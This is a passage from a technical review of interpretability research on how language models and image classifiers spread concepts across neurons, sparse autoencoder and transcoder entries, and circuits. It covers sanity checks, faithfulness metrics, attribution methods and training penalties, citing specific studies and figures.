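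The entries from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence that dictionaries capture what trained models learn, not that dictionaries fail to capture it.

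Another control keeps the trained model but makes part of the dictionary random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. Scores were also close for detecting named concepts (0.69 versus 0.72) and for changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 versus 0.72).

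The closest matches for interpretability and editing came from dictionaries in which each entry's output direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. This restriction is fairly loose, because a direction can meet it and still have a similarity of 0.6 with some other, useful direction. A random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 with that useful direction. These dictionaries may therefore have learned a good deal.

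When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the output directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. At one setting, the best single entry still detected named concepts as well as in an ordinary dictionary, with an accuracy of 0.70. The encoder could still learn when each entry should respond, and a description is tested only against those responses. A good description is therefore little evidence about the direction that the entry writes to the model.

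Nobody knows a real model's true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were active far more often than others, four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active.

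## Tracing circuits in neurons and in learned dictionaries

Unit descriptions cover one unit at a time, but a model's answer depends on many units acting on one another. A circuit is a small set of units, and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Circuit size is another way to compare bases. If a behaviour depends on 20,000 neurons but only 200 dictionary entries, the dictionary seems closer to the parts the model uses. Such comparisons long favoured dictionaries, but the result turned out to depend heavily on how researchers measured the neurons.

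### Faithfulness and completeness

Circuit tracing treats the model as a graph. Each node is a unit at a particular token position, so the same neuron at two positions counts as two nodes. Each edge is the influence of one node on another. To test a circuit, researchers need a number that measures the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues use the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. After "The secretaries near the cars", this is the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has".

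Write m(M) for the average of this number in the intact model M, and m(∅) for its average when every node is set to its mean. For a circuit C, m(C) is the average when only the nodes outside the circuit are set to their means, and m(C̄) is the average when only the circuit's own nodes are. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A lower completeness score is better, despite the name, because less of the behaviour survives without the circuit. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.8, the circuit's completeness is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.2.

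Faithfulness and completeness extend sufficiency and necessity to groups of units. If two neurons each carry a full copy of a signal and the next layer uses the larger value, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness score is also 1, because the other neuron still supplies the signal when the circuit is ablated. Only a circuit with both neurons scores perfectly on both measures.

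### Choosing the nodes

A large model has too many possible circuits to test them all, so researchers first estimate how much each node contributes. They usually run the model on the input and on a counterfactual one, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and multiply the change in the node's activation by the gradient of the logit difference. This estimate is called the node's attribution, and the circuit consists of the nodes with the highest attributions.

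The gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose a node's activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, and a later unit copies this value up to a maximum of 1. At 3, a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the node appears irrelevant, even though lowering its activation to 0 would lower the later unit's output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, the gradient is 1 at three points and 0 at the other seven. The average is therefore 0.3, and the attribution is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, close to the true effect of 1.

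A newer method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. In the example, the later unit turns 3 into 1, so the replacement multiplies its input by 1/3 and the attribution is exactly 1. RelP needs only one backward pass through the model, while Arora and colleagues used ten for Integrated Gradients. Where a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the ordinary rule assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12, while RelP assigns 3 to each. Arora and colleagues use the replacement only to choose nodes and test the resulting circuits on the original model.

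### A hundredfold difference from measuring the MLP elsewhere

Arora and colleagues compared bases on four sentence templates for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each template, they chose nodes using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 others. The dictionaries were sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on the model.

Earlier comparisons used MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues also tested MLP activations, which have a privileged basis, and found that these gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the outputs did. The structure of the MLP makes this plausible. Suppose a single neuron distinguishes plural from singular subjects, and its output vector has 4,096 entries of similar size. The distinction is carried by one activation node but spread over 4,096 output nodes, so a circuit that contains only a few of the output nodes loses most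 of the signal.

With Integrated Gradients, circuits of MLP activations were still somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary entries. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The overall pattern was the same in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and when the researchers chose nodes without counterfactual sentences.

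The earlier conclusion against neurons therefore depended on where researchers read the MLP and how they estimated importance. Neither choice is evidence of how the model represents grammatical number. The new result is limited too, because it concerns agreement in short, templated sentences, a simple behaviour that recurs constantly in text. Identifying the nodes that matter also leaves most of the connections between them unexplained. When Arora and colleagues selected edges as well, they needed about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness.

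A concept can also be spread across several neurons even when the circuit is small. In a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", several middle-layer neurons at the subject and the preposition mostly track whether the subject is plural, while several late-layer neurons at the last word track the form of the upcoming verb. Some of these neurons also have other uses. One in layer 19 goes negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

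### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next used the chat version of the model to trace a behaviour with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model might first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve Austin as the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had already used a cross-layer transcoder to find such steps in another model, so Arora and colleagues tested whether they could also find them using neurons.

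The tracing method selected 257 neurons for this question. From these, Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found:

- six neurons for "capital";
- six for "state";
- two for "Dallas";
- two for "Texas";
- four for "say a capital";
- three for "say Austin".

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

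The neurons fit their group names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand from a circuit more than ten times larger. The interventions are therefore better evidence than the labels. They show that a few neurons can control the intermediate step, but this circuit does not represent "Texas" with a single neuron.

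"Say a capital" comes closer to being a single unit. In most of 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of one layer-23 neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital. For addition, Arora and colleagues ran 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron that separated sums ending in that digit from all others with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 for neurons with the opposite sign.

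### Transcoder entries that match neurons

If neurons and dictionary entries give equally small circuits, it may be because many of them are the same units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

The neurons in these models can have strongly positive or negative activations, and the two signs often go with different kinds of input. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, each with its own input direction and output vector. They call a transcoder entry a neuron feature if its encoder vector is close to a neuron's input direction and its decoder vector is close to the same neuron's output vector. Close means a cosine similarity above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Matches this close do not arise by chance in spaces with over a thousand dimensions.

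Neuron features are a minority of the entries but a majority of the activity. At a layer two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, with a cutoff of 0.6, the shares were:

| Gemma 3 model | Neuron features among all entries | Neuron features among active entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

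The two columns differ because neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other entries. The shares also depend on the cutoff and the layer. With a cutoff of 0.7, averaged over the later half of each model, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of active entries, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. They were usually rarer in early layers.

Two case studies connect neuron features to known computations. After other researchers traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder entries that match these neurons. Removing the entries' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight transcoder entries that track a character's position within a line followed the response curve of a single neuron.

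### Which entries reflect the layer's own computation

If a transcoder entry closely matches a neuron, this suggests that the entry reflects structure already in the model, since the model's weights fix the neuron before anyone trains a transcoder. It is less clear whether the remaining entries do too. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this by retraining transcoders and comparing them with the layer's Jacobian.

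They trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. An entry counted as stable if the other transcoder had an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. In the narrowest pair, with about 32,000 entries each, 94% of neuron features were stable, compared with about 9% of other entries. With a million entries each, the figures were 91% and about 1%. Making the transcoder 32 times wider raised the number of stable entries only from 9,800 to 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons when each is counted once per sign.

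These transcoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries and sets the others to zero. The result was very different for JumpReLU, which keeps every entry that exceeds its own learned threshold. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 entries had about 67,000 stable entries but only 13,000 neuron features, so most of its stable entries were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these other entries are. Their conclusion that stable entries are mostly neuron features holds only for some ways of training a transcoder.

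The Jacobian is a table of how much each output of the layer changes when each input changes slightly. A transcoder also has a Jacobian, to which each active entry contributes through its encoder and decoder vectors. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The contribution from neuron features alone had about the same similarity, while the contribution from all the other entries together reached only about 0.05.

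The comparison does not favour neurons by design, because entries can match a Jacobian without resembling neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and each copies one of its two inputs to the output. Two entries that read and write along the rotated directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) produce the same Jacobian. The other entries in the real transcoder could have matched the Jacobian this way but did not. However, the Jacobian covers only small changes to the input, so it does not show how the entries would behave under a larger intervention. A similarity of 0.3 is also low, even for the whole transcoder.

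### What transcoders add

Transcoders do better than neurons on several other measures. They reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately than an equally sparse selection of its strongest neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that such a selection reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but only after they trained an extra linear map to correct the selection's output. This comparison favours the neurons because they trained the map partly to match the model's predictions, which transcoders are not usually trained to do.

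Single transcoder entries also represent bigrams, which are common pairs of words such as "social security", much better than single neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 bigrams in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. Depending on the layer, the best single neuron detected a bigram with an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, while the best transcoder entry reached between 0.96 and 0.99. Read-outs from eight neurons reached at least 0.98. Bigrams are thus good candidates for distributed concepts in the neuron basis, since a few neurons together represent them much better than any one does.

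A single detector can also score well without being specific to the bigram. For each bigram, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that activated the chosen unit most strongly. That text contained the bigram for 75.6% of the transcoder entries and for almost none of the neurons. The training method mattered again. In Qwen 3 4B, the share was 21.7% for one kind of transcoder and 2.6% for another with the same AUC.

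A sorting test gives a more general measure of how specific the units are. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages that activated one unit, ten that activated another, and an extra passage that it had to assign to one of the two. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder entries when all the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but their scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder entries' scores when the passages came from the whole range. Neurons therefore seem more polysemantic than transcoder entries at weaker activations.

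A polysemantic neuron's meanings can also be separated without replacing the neuron with a dictionary. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) do this in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* by looking for directions close to the neuron's weights that promote a small group of words far more than the rest of the vocabulary. To test these directions, they had a language model describe each one and write text to match the description. For 71% of the directions in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this text activated the neuron more than neutral text did. The best figure for sparse autoencoder entries was 49%, although those autoencoders were designed to describe the residual stream rather than individual neurons.

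A learned dictionary can represent a concept with a single unit even when the concept is distributed across several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active in layer 22. They found no neuron dedicated to the colour, but the transcoder had entries that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. They regard the case as preliminary and are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

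### Entries that the training method creates

A dictionary entry for "red" should count as a single unit that researchers have found for the concept only if it doesn't depend too much on how they trained the dictionary. The sparsity penalty used in training can affect which entries appear. Suppose a layer represents "blue" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so a blue square gives (1, 1). A dictionary with separate entries for the two concepts needs both at strength 1, and the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. An entry along (0.71, 0.71) can represent the blue square alone at strength 1.41, which gives a smaller penalty. If the dictionary is large enough, training therefore favours an entry for "blue square" even if the model treats the colour and the shape separately.

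The same arithmetic can produce absorption. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Training can reduce the penalty by adding the direction for the initial letter to the "lion" entry, so that the general entry does not activate on "lion". A researcher who took the general entry as the unit for "starts with L" would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the first letter of "lion". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites this example from Chanin and colleagues.

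Feature splitting occurs when one entry in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower entries in a larger one. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one entry for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three base64 entries, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Both sets of entries are reasonable, so the number of units for base64 depends on the size of the dictionary.

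Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would settle such questions. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they added single entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, using GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already represented.

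Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. The second one split an entry for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to provide canonical units for every task, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the researcher's purpose.

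The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomic entries. The second autoencoder also has a sparsity penalty and a chosen size, so its parts are no more certain to be the model's own units than the entries it breaks down. A model could also have a feature for the whole as well as for its parts, as in the example of lemonade and its tastes. Splitting and absorption are not inevitable either, since Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither appears in their transcoders under ordinary training.

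### Different features from different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a learned dictionary is unique by training sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the entries of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. An entry counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, only 30% were shared. For Pythia-160M, with 32,000 entries, 42% were shared. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each had no match in any of the other eight.

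One reply is that each dictionary may capture a different part of a larger set of real features. If a model had 300,000 features and each dictionary captured a random 131,000 of them, two dictionaries would share about 44% of their entries, even though every entry was real. Paulo and Belrose's results give this some support, since many unshared entries had descriptions that predicted their activity well. One such entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

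If two dictionaries differ because each has room for only some of the network's features, larger dictionaries should share more of their entries, but they shared fewer. The explanation can hold only if the extra entries go to rare features, and these are so numerous that two dictionaries seldom include the same ones. Good descriptions of the entries are also weak evidence that the network learned those features, because entries in dictionaries trained on random networks can have good descriptions too.

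Another reply is that the instability comes from particular training methods. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU autoencoders than with TopK ones, and more after longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of entries recurred, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries. These results and the 67,000 stable entries in the JumpReLU transcoder suggest that some training methods identify much more repeatable structure than others. Repeatability does not prove that the model uses an entry, since a method could produce the same artefact every time.

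The starting weights can determine whether a dictionary resembles the neuron basis. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, entries that were not neuron features often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. When they started the encoder at the neurons' input directions instead, the share of entries with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss, but faster. Two transcoders can therefore do equally well on the training objective even if only one consists mostly of neuron-like entries. An entry's existence is weak evidence that a concept has a single unit in the model, unless the entry also recurs, matches the layer's computation or passes an intervention test.

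### Whether circuits recur across examples and differ between tasks

Faithfulness and completeness describe a circuit's effect on one behaviour. They do not show whether the same units matter from one example to the next, or whether those units would matter equally for an unrelated task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined both questions in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic puzzles and school science questions.

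For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani took the 10% of units with the highest attributions as that example's circuit. The task circuit S contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit Cᵢ that belongs to the task circuit:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

For specificity, they compared the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. They also measured necessity, the extra damage from ablating the circuit compared with ablating a random set of the same size and composition, as a fraction of the original accuracy. They applied these measures to circuits of whole components, meaning attention heads and MLP blocks, and to circuits of MLP neurons. With a version of Integrated Gradients, the results were:

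| Units | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 percentage points |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. The size of the units explains much of the component result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a circuit of the top 10% has about 24. Of the 234, 26 are MLP blocks with large effects on almost every task, so the circuits for any two tasks consist of nearly the same blocks.

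In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder entries had an average reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, but their specificity was about the same. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition. Li and Subramani took 10% of all 239,616 neurons, about 24,000 per example, but for the dictionary they took 10% of only those entries whose activation differed between the original and counterfactual inputs, about 1,100 to 3,100 per example. The dictionary circuits therefore started out roughly ten times smaller, and the resulting task circuits had roughly a tenth as many entries as the neuron circuits had neurons. This need not contradict Arora and colleagues' finding of equal sizes.

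Which neurons end up in a circuit also depends heavily on the attribution method used to rank them. For the same task, on average only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either the RelP circuit or the Integrated Gradients circuit appeared in both. The contrast between components and neurons still held for both methods.

Examples of one task may need different concepts, so low reuse does not show that a model represents a concept differently each time. One of Li and Subramani's tasks asks which of two named people receives something. Ablating the 256 dictionary entries that recur across examples left Gemma 2 2B's accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's most important entries lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring entries represent the sentence template and that the entries that select the name vary with the example.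 Subject-verb agreement, by contrast, needs the same singular-plural distinction in every sentence, which may be one reason about 200 neurons were enough for it.

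## Training networks to change how concepts are spread

Circuit tracing, like most of the evidence so far, starts from a finished model. A researcher who finds a concept spread over 21 units in such a model can't tell whether the network needed that arrangement or merely ended up with it. Removing units doesn't settle this, because the remaining weights developed while those units were present. The alternative is to intervene earlier, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

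total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

Researchers can add a penalty to the training loss that measures how the network spreads its concepts, with a weight λ that sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. They train the same architecture with different values of λ, then check whether the spread and the performance have changed. If the spread changes but performance doesn't, the task doesn't require one particular arrangement. These experiments are less informative about how ordinary networks work, because ordinary networks are trained without this penalty.

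### Penalising class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, applied this design to image classifiers. They used the selectivity score from the ablation study by Morcos and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1. They averaged the score over the units in each layer and then over the layers, and trained networks to minimise

classification loss − α × average selectivity

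Training penalizes selective units when α is negative and rewards them when α is positive. The output layer was exempt because its units must be selective for the network to classify anything.

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starts at each setting. Without the penalty, ResNet18, an 18-layer network, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6% on the Tiny ImageNet images. Setting α to −1 reduced selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties eventually lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5.

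On CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer ResNet could lose 60% of its class selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and a twentyfold reduction lowered accuracy by about 2%. In a network similar to VGG16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about 1%. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is largely unnecessary for accuracy.

A network could satisfy the penalty and still be selective along directions that combine several units. Suppose two units have average activations of (1, 0.8) for cats and (0.8, 1) for dogs. Each unit's selectivity is only 0.2/1.8 = 0.11. But 2.78 times the first unit's activation minus 2.22 times the second's gives 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, so that direction is perfectly selective. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective directions. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional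 layers, where they barely changed. This suggests that in most layers the penalty reduced selectivity instead of only moving it from single units to combinations of units.

The score covers only the classes the network is trained to recognise. If half of those classes are furry animals, a unit that responds equally to all of them and to nothing else scores only 0.33, even though it represents "fur" very well on its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence about "cat" and "dog" than about the simpler concepts a network might use to recognise them.

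The timing of the penalty also matters. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Selectivity in its early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the data and then fell. A strong penalty on these layers (α = −20) clearly lowered accuracy when applied from the start, but had little effect when it began after the first pass or later. When the researchers removed the penalty after the first few passes, the network slowly recovered. Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if the trained network doesn't need them. This qualifies the 2020 conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because a mild penalty from the start (α = −1) made little difference in ResNet-50 either.

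### Penalising units that are active together

Leavitt and Morcos applied a penalty to the responses of single units, while Oskin penalised correlations between units. He used the model of logical units in which he had found the 21-unit clause-boundary pattern. He reasons that a shared building block must correlate with whatever uses it. If a "royalty" unit contributes to both a "king" unit and a "queen" unit, it is active whenever either of them is. A penalty on correlation should therefore discourage sharing.

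If v₁, v₂ and so on are the values that the logical units in a layer combine, and C is their number, the penalty is

1/(C(C − 1)) × Σ Rᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j

where

Rᵢⱼ = cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) / √(var(vᵢ) var(vⱼ))

is the correlation between two values over a batch of text. For three values with correlations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the penalty is (0.64 + 0.01 + 0)/3 = 0.22. Squaring makes one strong correlation much more costly than several weak ones.

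Oskin trained the model with five strengths of this penalty and measured two properties of its wiring. The first, the number of readers, is the count of later units whose input weights align with a concept's direction. The second, the number of inputs, is how many items from a list of tokens, earlier concepts and attention directions are needed to reconstruct what a unit responds to.

| Penalty strength λ | Mean correlation | Inputs per unit | Readers per concept |
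|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 20.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 14.9 | 1.4 |

Under the strongest penalty, the typical concept had between one and two readers instead of about 21, and the typical unit had 15 inputs instead of two. The most widely read concept went from about 1,200 readers to 46. The weakest penalty reduced both readers and inputs, and inputs per unit increased only under stronger penalties.

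The penalty did not harm language modelling. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy was 23.9% with the strongest penalty and 23.2% without it, and perplexity on ordinary held-out text was about the same. Each setting had only one training run, so the small improvement could be chance. But individual units did not become clearer. The share of the values that were both decisive and responsive to the input fell from 78% to 62%.

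The penalty made edits simpler and more precise. In the original model, changing a concept meant editing a group of units that were active together, with a median of 562 units per group. These edits also disturbed predictions at positions where the concept was absent, and stronger edits disturbed them more. In the penalised model, Oskin could change a concept by editing one unit, and the disturbance was roughly a hundred times smaller and did not grow with the strength of the edit.

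### Where a concept can be edited and where it comes from

Oskin writes that a concept which used to involve 562 units now sits on one, but also that the penalty did not concentrate concepts and even spread them more widely. Both descriptions of this result can be true because they concern different sides of a unit.

Suppose 500 units in the original model detect comparatives such as "bigger", each from the same two inputs, while the penalised model has a single unit for comparatives that combines 15 inputs. To change how the model uses comparatives, a researcher has to edit all 500 units in the original model but only one in the penalised model. However, finding out how the penalised model detects comparatives means tracing 15 inputs instead of two. The penalty has made the concept local for later layers, but has spread its computation over more inputs.

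The fall from 562 units to one is also weaker evidence about distributed codes than it seems. Oskin describes the 562 units as redundant copies, and redundant copies do not make up a distributed code. The penalty directly discourages units from being active together, so groups defined by joint activity were bound to shrink. The smaller side effects are more independent evidence that the wiring changed. Testing whether a distributed concept such as "clause boundary" moved to a single unit would require comparing the best unit with the whole block in the penalised model.

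The change made some predictions easier to explain. After "The cat is much bigger", the model predicts "than". Oskin calculated how much each component added to the score for "than" and found the equivalent of about 31 contributors in the original model and 15 in the penalised one. An ordinary transformer of the same size had about 1,200, so most of the reduction came from the logical units and their training rather than the new penalty. Other predictions still depended on hundreds of components.

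Oskin suspects that the penalty harms a model's ability to combine familiar concepts in new ways, because shared building blocks may help with this and the penalty leaves almost none. His tests of quality used text similar to the training data, so they could not detect this harm. It might also appear only in models with less spare capacity for the task, since rebuilding each concept separately uses more parameters than sharing it.

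### Specialised neurons without a penalty

A network may also develop single-concept neurons without any extra term in its loss, if the data favour them. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, studied this with artificial data in K clusters. Each cluster c has its own centre μ_c and its own direction v_c, and the target for an input x in that cluster is

y = g_c(x · v_c) + noise

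where g_c is a curve such as a sine. The network has to work out which cluster an input belongs to and then use the right direction for it, but training never supplies the cluster labels.

Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its weights lie almost entirely in the plane of one cluster's centre and direction. They count a specialised neuron as monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation comes from that cluster. In networks with 4,096 neurons trained on 25 clusters, the results depended on the activation function:

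| Activation function | Specialised, among active neurons | Monosemantic, among specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% |

Neurons with randomly oriented weights almost never met the standard for specialisation. But a specialised neuron isn't necessarily monosemantic, because weights that point towards one cluster can still produce activity on others. The ReLU network also had about 600 specialised neurons for 25 clusters, or 24 per cluster on average, so even a network with specialised neurons doesn't necessarily handle each cluster with a single neuron.

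A theorem in the same study explains how specialisation can begin. When the initial weights are very small, the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another's training. Each neuron then turns towards a direction that correlates strongly with the target. Under the theorem's assumptions, each stable direction belongs to a single cluster rather than a mixture. Each neuron is equally likely to settle on any cluster, so K log(K/η) neurons are enough to cover all K clusters with probability at least 1 − η. For 25 clusters and a probability of 99%, that is 196 neurons.

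The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the clusters are symmetrical, the target is a particular cubic curve, and training uses unlimited data and infinitely small steps. The theorem covers only an early stage of training, and it concerns specialised weights rather than monosemantic activity.

A second theorem compares networks that can use different directions for different clusters with kernel methods that apply one set of directions everywhere. The number of examples the networks need grows only as a power of K, while the kernel methods fail with any number that grows this way. The theorem shows that networks that can specialise have an advantage over methods that can't, but it doesn't show that a network with one neuron per concept learns faster than a network with distributed codes.

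These results are consistent with Kumar's finding that neurons in small networks mixed the relevant directions. His targets used the same few directions for every input, whereas here each direction matters in only one cluster. Whether neurons specialise therefore depends partly on the structure of the data.

### Transformers with very few connections

Researchers can also directly limit the connections within a network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then exchange information with only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many coordinates.

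Gao and colleagues compared these models with ordinary, dense ones on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform it when every other unit was fixed at its mean activation. When the two models had the same overall loss on code, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's.

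The quotation-mark circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP. One is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it comes very close to representing quote type on its own. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures the nesting depth of lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so the same number of brackets gives a weaker signal in a longer text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which may be too low to register as nesting. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full sparse model fails on long nested lists, and found the same weakness in dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about new inputs is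 better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Even in these sparse models, concepts in the more complicated tasks were spread over several units that also had other uses.

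It is also uncertain whether the circuits show what the full models do. The search keeps any small set of units that solves the task, and this set might solve it differently from the whole model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 blog post, reproduces the main results on simple English tasks, such as matching a pronoun to a name, but presents four lines of evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids the search by examining weights one at a time, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models.

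### The argument from equal performance

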